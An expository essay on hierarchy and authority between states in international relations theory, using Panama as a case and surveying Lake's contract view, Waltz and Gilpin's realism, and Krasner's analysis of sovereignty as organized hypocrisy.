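# Hierarchy and Authority Between States

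## Power, authority and sovereignty between states

International law treats states as equals, each governing its own territory and none owing obedience to another. In practice, some states host a stronger state's soldiers, adopt its currency, follow it into wars and leave much of their defense to it. Hierarchy theory, a body of work in the academic study of international relations, tries to explain these arrangements. Its central claim is that some of this obedience is more than submission to strength, because weaker states exchange part of their sovereignty for order and protection and come to regard the stronger state as entitled to give certain commands. Many scholars reject this claim, for different reasons.

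### Panama in the mid-1990s

In 1995, Panama was a member of the United Nations and legally independent. It had elected a president the year before, in a vote that observers called the freest in almost three decades, as Sullivan and Villarreal (2001) told the US Congress in *Panama-U.S. Relations*. It used US dollars, and its national currency, the balboa, was worth one dollar and existed only as coins. It had no army. The constitution, as amended, provides that the republic "shall not have an Army" and leaves outside threats to temporary police units and a general duty of citizens to take up arms (Constitute Project, *Panama 1972 (rev. 2004)*). Some 8,800 American troops were in Panama, according to Tierney (1995) in *The U.S. Still Needs Military Bases in Panama*. They were part of Southern Command, the headquarters that ran US military operations across Latin America.

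The American presence in Panama dated back to the canal. Sullivan and Villarreal recount that when Panama broke away from Colombia in 1903, it signed a treaty giving the United States permanent rights, "as if it were sovereign", over a strip some 50 miles long and 10 miles wide. Resentment of those rights grew in the 1960s. In 1977 the two governments agreed that by the end of 1999 the canal would pass to Panama and US forces would leave. A companion treaty, which has no end date, lets each country use military force inside Panama to reopen the canal if anyone closes it. The treaty gives both countries this right, but by the mid-1990s Panama had no army.

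Panama's economy shrank by about a quarter between 1987 and 1989, under US sanctions and a political crisis at home. In December 1989, after the canal treaties were signed but before the canal was handed over, US troops invaded and overthrew Manuel Noriega, the general who ruled the country. They installed Guillermo Endara, who by most accounts had won that May's election by three to one. Panama later abolished its army.

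Was this independence, domination or a bargain? One can make a fair case for each.

Panama's governments did sometimes refuse the United States. In 1996 Panama's president offered the United States free use of an air base for an international antidrug center, but talks collapsed in 1998 because the two sides could not agree on terms, and the last American troops left on schedule. In 2000 the next president resisted a request to fly antidrug missions from Panama. Tierney, who wanted the United States to keep some of its bases, proposed a deal between equals with Panama as landlord and the United States as tenant, which would be an unusual arrangement for a puppet state.

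The argument that the United States dominated the country starts with the invasion. John Lindsay-Poland, a critic of US policy writing for Foreign Policy In Focus, counted it as the twentieth US military intervention in the nation of 2.5 million people and estimated that it killed hundreds of civilians. The government that abolished the army had taken office with the backing of US troops, and the United States has a permanent treaty right to send troops back.

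Yet most Panamanians seem to have wanted the troops to stay. Tierney cites a congressional staff report that put support for some continued US military presence at 82 to 83 percent. Tierney was arguing for the bases, but Sullivan and Villarreal, who were not, also describe consistent majorities in favor. Even Lindsay-Poland, who wanted every base closed, acknowledged that many Panamanians were interested in keeping some, which he attributed to unemployment and a perceived dependence on military dollars. The chronology in International Constitutional Law's *Panama* is consistent with that explanation, reporting that 70 percent favored a continued presence in September 1995, mostly for economic reasons. Opponents were fewer but vocal. Some 30 labor, peasant and student groups joined forces against the bases, and protesters spoke of breaking Panama's dependence on the United States and recovering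 a national identity.

The basic facts are mostly undisputed. The three descriptions differ on why Panama went along, and answering that question requires more precise terms than "independent" or "dominated".

### Power and authority

In its plainest sense, power is one state's ability to get another to do something it otherwise would not, by threat, payment or other means. Authority is power that those subject to it accept as rightful, so they believe they have a duty to comply.

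The political scientist David Lake, the theory's best-known advocate, describes authority in *Regional hierarchy* (Lake, 2009) as a set of linked rights and duties. If a ruler A has authority over a set of subordinates B, A has a right to issue commands. That right implies that B has a duty to comply where possible, and this duty gives A a further right to enforce the commands if B does not comply. Those ruled confer these rights through their collective acceptance, so the ruler cannot create them by announcing them.

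Authority includes a right to enforce, so it is compatible with coercion. A police officer who arrests a thief uses force, and nearly everyone watching thinks the officer is entitled to. Whether the United States had authority in Panama depends on how Panamanians saw the matter. The 1989 invasion does not by itself prove that the United States lacked authority there, and the quiet years that followed do not prove that it had any.

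Majority support for the bases does not settle whether the United States had authority over Panama either. People can comply with a stronger state because they fear it, because they benefit from complying, or because they think they ought to, and only the last of these is authority. A shopkeeper in Panama City who wanted the soldiers to stay because they spent money did not necessarily think the United States had any right to give Panama orders. Real obedience is presumably a mixture of all these motives, which is a large part of why the subject is so contentious.

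For Lake, authority is a relation between the dominant state, which commands, and the citizens who together make up the subordinate state, which complies. The citizens do not all have to accept this authority. If enough of them grant the dominant state authority over some area of policy, the grant binds the rest, much as a law binds people who voted against it. On this view, the Panamanian protesters could have been under American authority while rejecting it. The definition does not specify how many citizens are enough.

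### Why anarchy seems to rule authority out

Most scholars of international relations start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, and states can trade, keep treaties and live at peace for decades under it. Kenneth Waltz built his theory on this idea in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which put it at the center of the field.

Whether anarchy rules out authority between states depends on how one defines authority. On the formal-legal conception, an existing lawful institution has to confer it. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, an action-film actor who became governor of California because the state's constitution allowed for a recall election and he won it. The office and its powers already existed. No lawful institution stands above states that could appoint one to govern another, so no state can have formal-legal authority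 over another. If this is the only kind of authority, no state has any authority over another.

Lake denies that authority derived from law is the only kind. Relational authority rests on an exchange in which the ruler supplies order, meaning protection of persons, property and promises, and the ruled comply. As the exchange continues, they come to share an understanding that the ruler may make certain demands. This kind of authority does not require an existing constitution. Social contract theorists explain the origin of the state in roughly this way, and the first rulers can hardly have got their authority from a law that did not yet exist. If authority could arise like this among individuals, Lake sees no reason in principle why it could not arise between states.

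Lake also points to a fallacy of division in the reasoning from anarchy, since what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts. A village may have no mayor while one of its families takes orders from another. Likewise, the world can lack a government while some states rule others. This seems logically right, but it shows only that such relationships are possible, and evidence is needed to establish whether any exist.

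In an authority relationship between states, one side may issue new commands within some domain, and the other has a duty to obey them. A treaty alone does not create such a relationship, because two equals can sign a treaty and each then owes only what is written in it.

### Legitimacy as belief and as justification

Calling an institution's power "rightful" can either describe what people believe or express the speaker's own judgment. Buchanan and Keohane separate these two senses in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution has normative legitimacy if it actually has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it does. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people who argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are typically arguing about normative legitimacy.

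A regime can have sociological legitimacy without having a moral right to rule. The rulers of a colony might control the schools and the press, and use them to teach three generations that the inhabitants are unfit to govern themselves. If the inhabitants believe this and obey from a sincere sense of duty, the regime's sociological legitimacy is about as high as it can be, but most people today would say that the rulers have no moral right to be there. *Critical responsiveness*, a paper in political philosophy about this gap, argues that a fit between a regime's conduct and its subjects' values does not show that the subjects have reason to support the regime, and that one must first ask how they came to believe in its legitimacy.

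Hierarchy theory uses the sociological sense. In this it follows the sociologist Max Weber, for whom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains, every system of authority has its basis in a belief. To say that the United States had authority over Panama is therefore to make a claim about what Panamanians thought they owed, and one could accept it while holding that the United States should never have been there. Readers who miss this tend to take the theory for an apology for empire. (Some of its critics do not miss it, and make a similar charge on better grounds.)

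### Two uses of "hierarchy", and how much of it there can be

Scholars use "hierarchy" in two ways. It can mean a ranking of states by wealth, military strength and prestige, or a relation of rule in which one state commands and another complies. The survey chapter *Hierarchy* describes a similar split between a narrow meaning, which covers relations of authority that challenge state sovereignty, and a broad one, which includes the deeper inequalities that shape those relations. *Hierarchies in World Politics* (Bially Mattern and Zarakol 2016) uses the broad meaning and argues that hierarchies stratify and rank other kinds of actors as well as states. *Embedded authority* (MacDonald 2017) objects that this usage loses what is distinctive about hierarchy, which is more than inequality and requires that a dominant actor have some control over a subordinate one.

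States can be ranked, for example by wealth, and still be in anarchy, with no authority above them. Switzerland is far richer than Panama but gives it no orders. Only rule by one state over another contradicts anarchy. From here on, unless otherwise noted, "hierarchy" means a relation of rule, in which one state has authority over some of another's actions.

Hierarchy in this sense is a matter of degree. Lake numbers the actions that B might take from 1 to n. A may have authority over only actions 1 to 5, leaving the rest to B. If A's authority later extends to actions 1 to 8, the hierarchy has grown. For example, B might accept that A can forbid it to ally with A's rivals but deny that A can order it into a war. If A has authority over none of B's actions, and neither does any other outside actor, B has full Westphalian sovereignty, which means that no outside actor holds authority within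 its territory. (This is one of four meanings of sovereignty that the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished.) If A has authority over all n actions, B decides nothing for itself. Empires are near that end of the scale, and most of the interesting cases fall in between.

Counting actions is best treated as an illustration, because actions do not come in units and a say over whom a country fights matters more than a say over its fishing permits. The illustration is still useful because it divides sovereignty into parts that a state can keep or give up separately. Panama could hold its seat at the United Nations, run its own courts and sign its own treaties while Washington in effect made its monetary policy. Lake's index of security hierarchy ranks Panama as the state most subordinate to the United States in 1995.

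### The positions and where they part

Six positions compete to explain cases of this kind.

- Realists hold that no state rules another by right, so that Panama complied because a far stronger state could make refusal expensive.
- On the view that sovereignty is "organized hypocrisy", states profess the rule of non-interference and break it whenever strength and interest allow, so that a UN seat and a foreign garrison can sit side by side without any authority to reconcile them.
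- The contract view, as Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, puts it, is that states appear to trade some of their sovereignty for protection from external threats.
- According to the view of hierarchy as rule through elites, which Lake (2020), in *How to Run an Empire*, sets out, the United States governs indirectly through local groups that want roughly what it wants, and where such a group is small its rule is autocratic and the hierarchy illegitimate.
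- Constructivists, who study how shared ideas make political facts, hold that common understandings of who leads and who follows shape what states want before any bargain begins.
- Postcolonial critics see today's hierarchies as continuations of colonial conquest and racial ranking, in which the weaker party never had a say over the starting terms.

Two of these are Lake's, and the second partly corrects the first. If a dominant state rules through a friendly minority, "Panama consented" may mean only that some Panamanians consented and that they benefited from the arrangement. So one dispute is over whose acceptance counts: the government's, that of the groups around it, or that of citizens at large.

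Another question is whether duty affects what subordinate states do. Realists can grant that these states talk of obligation and still predict that power and interest alone will determine how far they obey. The contract view requires some compliance that neither fear nor profit explains, and such compliance is hard to observe. Soldiers, alliances and exchange rates are easy to count, but they look much the same whether the people living with them feel obliged or coerced, and the positions differ over what such counts measure.

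Constructivists and postcolonial critics question where the consent came from. When a state has spent decades shaping a neighbor's economy, schools and officer corps, the neighbor may agree to what it wants, but it is unclear how strongly that agreement indicates a free exchange.

The positions also lead to different predictions about what happens if a dominant state stops observing the limits it once accepted on its power. On the contract view, subordinates should withdraw their acceptance and begin to resist or turn to other states, even though the dominant state is as strong as before. A realist would expect much less change, at least until the balance of power shifts.

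## The realist case that no state rules another by right

Realists accept that Panama did much of what the United States wanted, but they doubt that it acted from any sense of duty. Kenneth Waltz gave this doubt its most systematic form. His argument starts with the general question of how politics among states differs from politics inside one.

### Waltz's argument

Waltz wanted to explain why states with very different rulers and beliefs behave so similarly. Monarchies, republics and communist dictatorships have all armed themselves against strong neighbors. He thought the character of individual governments could not account for this, so he looked at the situation they share, which he called structure. In *Theory of International Politics* he defined a political structure by three parts:

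- The ordering principle, meaning how the units stand toward one another, which can be hierarchic, as it is inside a state, or anarchic.
- The functions of the units. Inside a state, courts, parliaments and armies do different jobs. States themselves hardly specialize, since each one taxes, makes laws, polices its territory and sees to its own defense.
- The distribution of capabilities, meaning how wealth and military strength are spread across the units and, above all, how many great powers there are.

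Waltz argued that the ordering principle among states is anarchy. Anarchy pushes every state to look after all its own basic needs, which makes states alike in function, so he leaves function out of the analysis. Only the distribution of capabilities still varies, so his theory relies almost entirely on power for its explanations.

Realists next argue that states must rely on self-help, because an invaded state has no police to call, only allies who may not come. No state can be sure of another's future intentions, so each has reason to avoid relying on others for its survival. Even cooperation that would benefit both sides carries a risk, because the partner might gain more and later use the advantage against it. Waltz assumed only that states want to survive, not that they are greedy or especially clever, and he borrowed the rest of his argument from the economics of markets. Firms that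 ignore their costs go bankrupt, and the survivors copy the successful ones. Similarly, states that ignore power suffer for it, and other states learn from watching them.

Balancing follows from self-help. A state that grows much stronger than its neighbors could threaten them whatever it intends today, so they try to offset its strength. A balance can therefore form even if no state aims at one. Waltz (2000) names two ways to balance, internal efforts and alliances with other states. He adds that competition among several great powers is more complicated than competition between two, because each must estimate the strength of more rivals.

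Waltz contrasted states with the factions of a political party. Once a party has picked its candidate, the losing factions usually rally to the winner, because defeat does not endanger them and the winner will have jobs to hand out. States that are free to choose join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them.

Authority has almost no place in this view. Waltz conceded that traces of it might appear among states, but he thought they derived almost directly from states' capabilities. Great powers may speak of their responsibilities and small ones of their obligations, but on his account one could predict most of what both do from their relative strength.

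Waltz did not regard the absence of a ruler over states as a misfortune. He argued that it leaves states insecure but also free, and that any government strong enough to protect them all would be worth fighting to control. Prichard (2024), in *Kenneth Waltz's Kantian moral philosophy*, reads this defense of the "virtues of anarchy" as a moral theory rooted in Immanuel Kant, and notes that Waltz called himself a Kantian. If this reading is right, Waltz was making a normative claim as well as a descriptive one. One could accept the normative claim that states are better off without a master and still find that some of them have one.

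### Obedience without duty

How would a realist explain a state that does as it is told? One can put the reasoning as a small inequality. Suppose that complying with a demand costs a weak state *c*, and that it earns a benefit *b*, such as aid or protection, which it would otherwise lose. If it refuses, the strong state punishes it with probability *p*, and the punishment does damage *s*. The weak state then complies when

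*b* + *ps* > *c*.

Someone who believes in authority between states would add a term *d* on the left for the weight the weak state gives to its duty to comply. Realists claim that *d* is close to zero, or at least too small to change many decisions. If *b*, *p*, *s* and *c* already account for who obeys and when, authority adds nothing to the explanation.

Panama fits this reading fairly well. It could do without an army because the United States would fight for the canal in any case. The money from the bases is part of *b*. Panama could let the antidrug talks fail because Washington was unlikely to invade over an airfield (*p* was tiny).

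Panama's failure to balance against the United States is also consistent with realism. Waltz expected balancing from states that are free to choose, but Panama was so small that it would have added almost nothing to a coalition, and no rival great power was close enough to protect it. Its lack of resistance is therefore weak evidence of consent.

This reading is a little too easy, because it can explain both Panama's obedience and its refusal as serving Panama's interest. Unless someone estimates the costs and benefits before the decision, the inequality can fit any outcome. The same problem applies to *d*, which a proponent of authority can make as large as the case requires. Waltz wrote about broad patterns, mainly among great powers, and did not claim to explain particular decisions. The realist account of small states' obedience is therefore an extension of his theory, and evidence for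 balancing among great powers does not automatically support it.

### Gilpin on order and prestige

A theory with so little account of command seems to fit poorly with a history full of empires. Robert Gilpin, another American realist, made empires central to his own theory. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he accepted that states live in anarchy but held that strong states exercise a good deal of control over the system, though never complete control, since that would make change impossible. He thought the most common arrangement, at least until modern times, was imperial or hegemonic, with a single powerful state dominating the lesser ones.

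Gilpin looked for the international counterpart of each instrument of domestic rule. He matched government with the dominance of great powers, property rights with the division of territory, law with the rules of the system, and authority with what he called the hierarchy of prestige.

He defined prestige as a reputation for power, above all military power, together with a perceived willingness to use it. A state with prestige seldom has to fight or even threaten, because its neighbors can foresee how a fight would end and concede in advance. An observer sees only polite negotiation. States acquire prestige chiefly by using power successfully, especially by winning wars.

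In hierarchy theory, prestige in this sense is not authority. A shop owner who pays a gang because of its reputation also yields without a fight, but feels no duty to pay. But Gilpin also wrote that lesser states follow a leader partly because they accept the existing order as legitimate and useful, and that their ruling elites often come to identify with the dominant power. He traced a great power's "right to rule" to three sources: victory in the last hegemonic war, his term for a great war over leadership; the public goods it supplies, such as security and a working economic order; and values it shares with other states. Supplying security in return for acceptance is nearly the same as the central bargain in Lake's theory.

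Gilpin and Lake disagree about how much each source matters. Gilpin judged that public goods and shared values usually give little or no support to one state's rule over another, so that rule rests mainly on victory and the proven ability to enforce one's will. He did not measure this. If he was wrong about their relative importance, much of his account could still hold as a theory of authority.

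On Gilpin's account, past deference is not always evidence of authority. Reputations change more slowly than capabilities, so other states may keep deferring to a declining state after it has lost the strength that warranted it. Rising states eventually press for changes that match their new power, and Gilpin thought war had usually settled the matter. Until then, weaker states may obey a ruler who can no longer compel them. Their obedience looks just like a sense of duty, but they may only be relying on outdated information about the ruler's strength.

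### Is it a fallacy to reason from the system to its parts?

Lake argues that realists commit a fallacy of division when they infer anarchic relationships from an anarchic system. Whether he is right depends on what "anarchy" means. *Anarchy in International Relations*, a survey of the concept, identifies two senses of the word that are central to the field. Anarchy can mean the lack of a common superior or a horizontal relation between nominally equal states. The first describes the whole system and the second describes pairs of states, so Lake is right that the first does not establish the second.

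It is less clear that Waltz made this mistake. He allowed that an anarchic system can contain hierarchic elements that limit some states' sovereignty, but he argued that the surrounding anarchy strongly shapes them. Read this way, the step from system to parts is a causal argument rather than a logical error. No higher court or police can enforce the bargain, so a weak state that hands over its defense has no remedy if the protector cheats, and the protector has only its own strength to rely on if the weak state defects. Such bargains should be rare and shallow, and should last only while the stronger party has the means to hold them together.

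Lake responds that the ordering principle varies by region and that dominant states tend to gather subordinates in clusters. Protecting a second country in a region takes fewer resources once the dominant state already protects one, and each subordinate can feel safer knowing that the same power restrains its neighbors. In his view, some peaceful regions that scholars describe as communities of equals that learned to cooperate under anarchy are better described as hierarchies, at least in their early stages.

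A realist can accept all these facts and explain them by power rather than right. On this view, a region where one state is far stronger than the rest is peaceful because no other state there could win a war against its wishes. The arrangement lasts only as long as the power behind it. In 1989, the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed within months of it becoming clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them.

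That example is weaker evidence than it seems. A contract theorist would say that Moscow had ruled those countries largely by coercion, so nothing else held them. More importantly, both sides expect authority to fail when power does. On Lake's account, the dominant state must deliver protection, and a state that has lost its strength cannot. Governments at home also lose their authority when they can no longer keep order, yet few people conclude that domestic authority was an illusion. Rule between states may require power and still involve more than power. Testing the two views against each other requires a case in which power stays the same and something else changes.

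### How anarchy became the central assumption

Historians of international relations disagree about whether the field has always been about anarchy, as students often learn. Schmidt argues in *The Political Discourse of Anarchy* (1998) that the idea has connected scholars' discussions throughout the field's development. Jack Donnelly argues in *The Discourse of Anarchy in IR* (2015) that it became central only recently. He counted the word's occurrences in books on international relations and found an average of 6.9 before 1979, the year of Waltz's book, and 35.5 afterward.

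The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Schmidt traces a theme, the problem of political life without a central authority, which writers can discuss at length without calling it "anarchy". Donnelly asks when writers began using that word as an explanation. Early users of the word also meant something different by it. When the British pacifist G. Lowes Dickinson published *The European Anarchy* in 1916, he was not describing the permanent condition of states that later realists had in mind. Donnelly credits Philip Kerr's *Pacifism Is Not Enough* (1935) with the first use in the modern sense.

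Donnelly's history removes long agreement among scholars as an argument for Waltz's view. If anarchy became central to the field only after 1979, a scholar who doubts that it governs every relationship between states is questioning one influential book rather than a century of consensus. Waltz could still be right, because a concept can be both new and correct, and counting words does not show whether states balance against power.

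Schmidt's history helps the critics in another way. Lake cites it on how the formal-legal idea of authority entered the study of international relations. If scholars inherited that idea, their definition partly assumed the absence of authority between states before they had studied those relations. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it does not weaken the causal argument about unenforceable bargains.

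Donnelly's objections to the theory itself are more fundamental. *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* (Donnelly, 2023) argues that ordering principle, functions and capabilities do not describe political structures accurately or usefully, though most of the field still takes the scheme for granted. Donnelly criticizes the treatment of functions most strongly. Waltz holds that states under anarchy all do the same jobs. But *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities* (Donnelly, 2023) points out that great powers manage international affairs in ways that lesser powers do not, which Waltz himself had emphasized.

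Waltz could have answered that states face the same tasks and differ only in their ability to perform them. The biggest man on the street may break up fights without being a constable. Whether great powers are more like the big man or the constable depends on whether other states think great powers have a right to intervene, and Waltz's three-part definition of structure does not include such beliefs.

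### When a dominant state turns harsh but stays strong

A dominant state might keep its army and wealth but begin to bully the states that depend on it, a possibility that American policy in 2025 and 2026 has made less hypothetical. For Waltz, the state's power matters more than the bullying. Such power worries other states even when the state that holds it behaves well, so those that can balance against it already have reason to, and those that cannot will keep complying. He expected other states to balance eventually against the United States after the Cold War, but admitted that his theory could not predict when, which makes his prediction hard to disprove.

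In Gilpin's account, prestige comes from the successful use of power, so a state that coerces one neighbor into complying may find the next more obliging. It loses goodwill, but by his estimate goodwill had contributed little to its influence.

Some realists expect harsh conduct to provoke a stronger reaction. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that perceived aggressive intentions are part of what makes a state threatening. On his view, harsh conduct can drive allies away through fear alone, without any change in capabilities or loss of legitimacy.

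So a subordinate can start to arm itself or look for other partners without contradicting realism. In terms of the inequality, harsh treatment may reduce *b*, if the dominant state withdraws aid or others stop trusting its promises, while raising *p* and *s*. Compliance could therefore rise or fall without any change in duty. The contract view adds that *d* also falls, which should change the pattern of defection. Realists expect resistance mainly from states that can do without the dominant state or have another protector available. If authority had affected compliance, some states should also begin to refuse demands they used to accept, even though refusing now leaves them worse off than complying would.

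## Sovereignty as organized hypocrisy

Waltz's account of how states behave starts from the assumption that they are independent. Stephen Krasner, whom colleagues usually class as a realist, questioned how independent they had ever been. In *Sovereignty* (1999), he argued that sovereignty had never been intact, in reply to the many writers of the 1990s who thought that global markets and human rights law were wearing it away. Rulers want above all to stay in power, he argued, and they have respected one another's independence only when it helped them.

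### Four things called sovereignty

Part of the confusion, he thought, came from using one word for four things:

- Domestic sovereignty is the authority of a government within its own state, together with its actual control over what happens there.
- Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as goods, money, people and diseases.
- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which brings the right to sign treaties and join international organizations.
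- Westphalian sovereignty is freedom from outside authority at home.

Some of these kinds of sovereignty concern authority, and some concern control, the ability to make something happen. Interdependence sovereignty concerns only control, since a government that cannot stop smugglers still has the right to stop them. International legal and Westphalian sovereignty concern authority, and domestic sovereignty concerns both. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, a long review of the book, would drop interdependence sovereignty from the list because he reserves the word "sovereignty" for constitutional authority.

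The name "Westphalian" is misleading. According to *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001), the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, limited rulers' authority at home, although scholars often credit it with making each ruler supreme there. The treaties required Catholic and Lutheran princes in Germany to let subjects of the other faith worship in private, and France and Sweden guaranteed the terms. The rule against interfering in another state's affairs came from two eighteenth-century jurists, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff. Latin American governments, which were weak and had much to gain from the rule, championed it in the nineteenth century. The United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s.

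A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. Taiwan's government runs the island and takes no orders from abroad, but most states do not recognize it. Paraguay endorses its sovereignty and China denies it, as Beverley and Limbaugh note in *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025). Other states do recognize the members of the European Union, but the rulings of the European Court of Justice override their national law, and a majority of governments can adopt a trade policy that binds the rest. Krasner (2004), in *The Hole in the Whole*, points out that the members used their international legal sovereignty to sign the treaties that reduced their Westphalian sovereignty. In 1995 Panama also had international legal sovereignty, but a foreign power's permanent right to send in troops left its Westphalian sovereignty incomplete.

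### Why rulers keep a norm that they break

Krasner bases his explanation on a distinction from the organization theorists James March and Johan Olsen. Under a logic of appropriateness, people ask what someone in their position ought to do and follow the rule that fits. Under a logic of consequences, they ask what each course of action would bring about and choose the one they prefer. A president thinking of toppling a hostile government next door might ask whether states may do such things, or whether it would work and what losses it would bring. Krasner accepts that both kinds of reasoning affect rulers, but he holds that in relations between states they usually act on the logic of consequences.

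Rulers violate sovereignty norms partly because they keep office by satisfying people at home, who may care little about a foreign country's autonomy. Strong states can also coerce weak ones at modest risk. And international norms contradict one another, while no court above states can decide which one applies. For example, the Soviet bloc and the West both signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which endorsed non-intervention in its sixth principle and freedom of thought, conscience and religion in its seventh. Western governments later pressed Moscow over human rights and denied that this was interference.

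Krasner called this pattern organized hypocrisy, a term he borrowed from Nils Brunsson, who had studied local politics in Sweden. A town council that promises both lower taxes and better services will eventually act against one of its promises, but it has no reason to withdraw either. Rulers likewise keep the norm of non-intervention after breaking it because it is still useful to them. They can cite it against foreign critics, and weak states have little else to cite. The norm also has no obvious replacement, since few people in former colonies want to return to colonial rule. Politicians occasionally admit the hypocrisy, as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did in his January 2026 speech at Davos.

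Krasner cites a count by the political scientist John Owen, who found 198 forcible interventions to change another state's regime between 1555 and 2000. That is a little under one every two years across the whole system, a rate that could seem high or low. Philpott objects that Krasner's book gives no standard for judging how often rulers must break a norm before it stops describing what they do, because it does not compare the breaches with the occasions on which states left each other alone.

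Krasner admits that he picked most of his cases because they were breaches of sovereignty. He therefore also examined the major peace settlements from Westphalia to the 1995 Dayton Accords, which ended the war in Bosnia, and found that every one compromised some state's autonomy. This sample is fairer, but victors are unusually free to dictate terms at the end of a war, so breaches may be less common in ordinary years.

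### Four ways to compromise a state's autonomy

Krasner classifies breaches of Westphalian sovereignty by whether the state that loses autonomy ends up better off, at least in its rulers' view, and whether that state's conduct depends on what the other side does.

| Mode | Better off? | Depends on the other side? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Yes | No | European Convention on Human Rights, 1953 |
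| Contract | Yes | Yes | Foreign control of Ottoman revenues, 1881 |
| Coercion | No | Yes | Treaty of Berlin, 1878 |
| Imposition | No | No | Polish Minority Treaty, 1919 |

The European Convention on Human Rights lets individuals bring complaints against their own governments. Decisions under it changed detention practices in Belgium and trial procedures in Sweden, and neither country made its compliance conditional on the other's. Rulers who sign a convention that nobody enforces give up much less. By September 1987 East Germany had ratified 16 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments, and the United States six.

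In 1875 the Ottoman Empire could not pay its foreign debts. In 1881 it agreed to let a council chosen by its creditors take over certain revenues, including those from the salt and tobacco monopolies. By 1912 the council's administration had more than 8,000 employees. The creditors got security for their money, and the Ottomans regained access to foreign loans. If either side had broken the agreement, the other would have wanted to abandon it too.

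In Berlin in 1878, the great powers made religious equality a condition of recognizing new Balkan states such as Serbia. The would-be rulers wanted unconditional recognition, but they had some room to bargain and could hope to evade the terms later. In 1919, the victors of the First World War demanded similar but far more detailed terms from Poland. For example, Poland could not hold elections on a Saturday, because voting would have violated the Jewish Sabbath. Poland's leaders had nothing to bargain with, and without the treaty they would have had no state to rule. The victors never accepted matching obligations toward their own minorities.

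The Polish case does not fit this scheme well. A leader who gets a state with conditions attached is better off than one who gets no state, so by Krasner's test the treaty could count as a contract. He classes it as imposition because Poland could not refuse, which is a judgment about leverage rather than gain. The Ottoman case has the opposite problem. Lake (2003) observes in *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* that outsiders imposed nearly all of these restrictions, including many that Krasner classes as contracts, as conditions for recognition or for loans to avoid bankruptcy.

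Whether a state gained from a deal depends on the baseline for comparison, which a strong state can sometimes change. In Krasner's account of coercion, the strong state removes the status quo as an option, so the weak one prefers signing to refusing but is still worse off than before. This account helps with established states that lose something they had, but it is harder to apply to states that did not yet exist.

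### Breaches without accepted authority

Krasner shares the realists' low opinion of norms. His book concludes that where rulers hold different norms, "clubs can always be trump". Keohane (2010) quotes this line in *Stephen Krasner* but argues that Krasner is at most a "subversive Realist".

Krasner differs from realists mainly over what a state is. Realists predict a state's behavior from the pressures other states put on it, which assumes that its government is free to weigh those pressures. After Soviet troops ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, Moscow determined who governed there and how. In Poland, a Soviet marshal served for a time as defense minister, and Krasner notes that Soviet officers headed eight of the twenty sections of the internal security ministry. What Poland stood to gain or lose cannot explain much of its behavior if the officials making that judgment answered to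 Moscow.

A realist could reply, as Lake points out, that only weak states suffer such treatment and that the great powers remain independent of one another. This defends Waltz's theory of great powers, but it means the theory explains little about most of the world's states.

Krasner disagrees with the contract theorists about how to interpret lasting breaches of sovereignty. Lake considers many of the continuing restrictions in Krasner's catalog forms of hierarchy, though he excludes orders that rest on force alone. He also thinks that arrangements such as the minority-rights treaties failed as hierarchies, because the strong powers did not enforce them or the new states denied their legitimacy.

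Krasner can explain why the treaties failed without mentioning legitimacy. Once the powers had recognized a state, they could not easily withdraw recognition, so its leaders lost their main reason to comply. In his view, an arrangement lasts only if it is a self-enforcing equilibrium, meaning that everyone able to upset it sees no better alternative. American influence in West Germany lasted because US troops were in the country, the Soviet threat was close, American economic support was valuable, and leading Germans wanted democracy and capitalism anyway.

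Neither explanation requires anyone to feel a duty to obey. Krasner allows that people may act on principle as well as interest, so a sense of duty could help an arrangement last, but the fact that it lasts does not show that people feel one. Lake agrees that authority has to be self-enforcing, so the two disagree less than it seems. He also makes a claim about why people comply, which a list of long-lived arrangements cannot confirm.

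### Do norms shape what rulers want?

Constructivists think Krasner looks for the effects of norms in the wrong place. Philpott argues that he judges norms only by whether rulers comply with them, and so misses how norms of sovereignty create states and help establish their authority. In the Balkans, for example, the great powers could use recognition to put pressure on Serbia in 1878 only because its leaders wanted a sovereign state rather than a privileged province within an empire. If they wanted this because of shared ideas about sovereignty, the norm had already had much of its effect before the bargaining began, and later breaches would be poor evidence that it was weak.

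Krasner answers that the rule against outside authority within a state does not define sovereignty the way the rules of chess define chess. A player who moves a bishop straight ahead is no longer playing chess. But when a ruler lets foreign bondholders manage part of the state's finances, other rulers understand what has happened and need not conclude that the state has stopped being sovereign.

Krasner's argument seems right about non-intervention but less convincing about recognition. He shows that rulers bend the rules of sovereignty, but doesn't explain why nearly all of them want to be sovereign. He himself wrote in 2004 that sovereignty had become "the only game in town".

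It is hard to tell from rulers' behavior whether they believe in a norm because, as Keohane observes, leaders who do not believe in a widely held norm have good reason to imitate those who do. He thinks norms are easier to detect when following them requires sacrifice. In 1816 Britain bombarded Algiers to suppress piracy and lost more than a hundred men, though it had no significant material interest at stake. It was campaigning against the African slave trade and feared that others would accuse it of double standards if it tolerated the enslavement of Europeans. A norm does seem to have led Britain to attack another ruler's city.

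### Shared sovereignty

After the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, Krasner went from describing breaches of Westphalian sovereignty to recommending some. In *Sharing Sovereignty*, Krasner (2004) argued that the usual rules of recognition and non-intervention no longer work for collapsed and badly governed countries. Foreign aid and short UN administrations are based on the assumption that such a country will soon manage alone. He thought this was often wishful thinking, but also that a return to trusteeship would look too much like colonialism.

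Krasner proposed shared sovereignty, in which a recognized government signs an agreement that gives outsiders a part in running some of its institutions indefinitely. Sierra Leone had already made a similar arrangement to try war crimes. Under a treaty with the United Nations, the Secretary-General appointed the prosecutor and a majority of the judges on a special court that took precedence over national courts.

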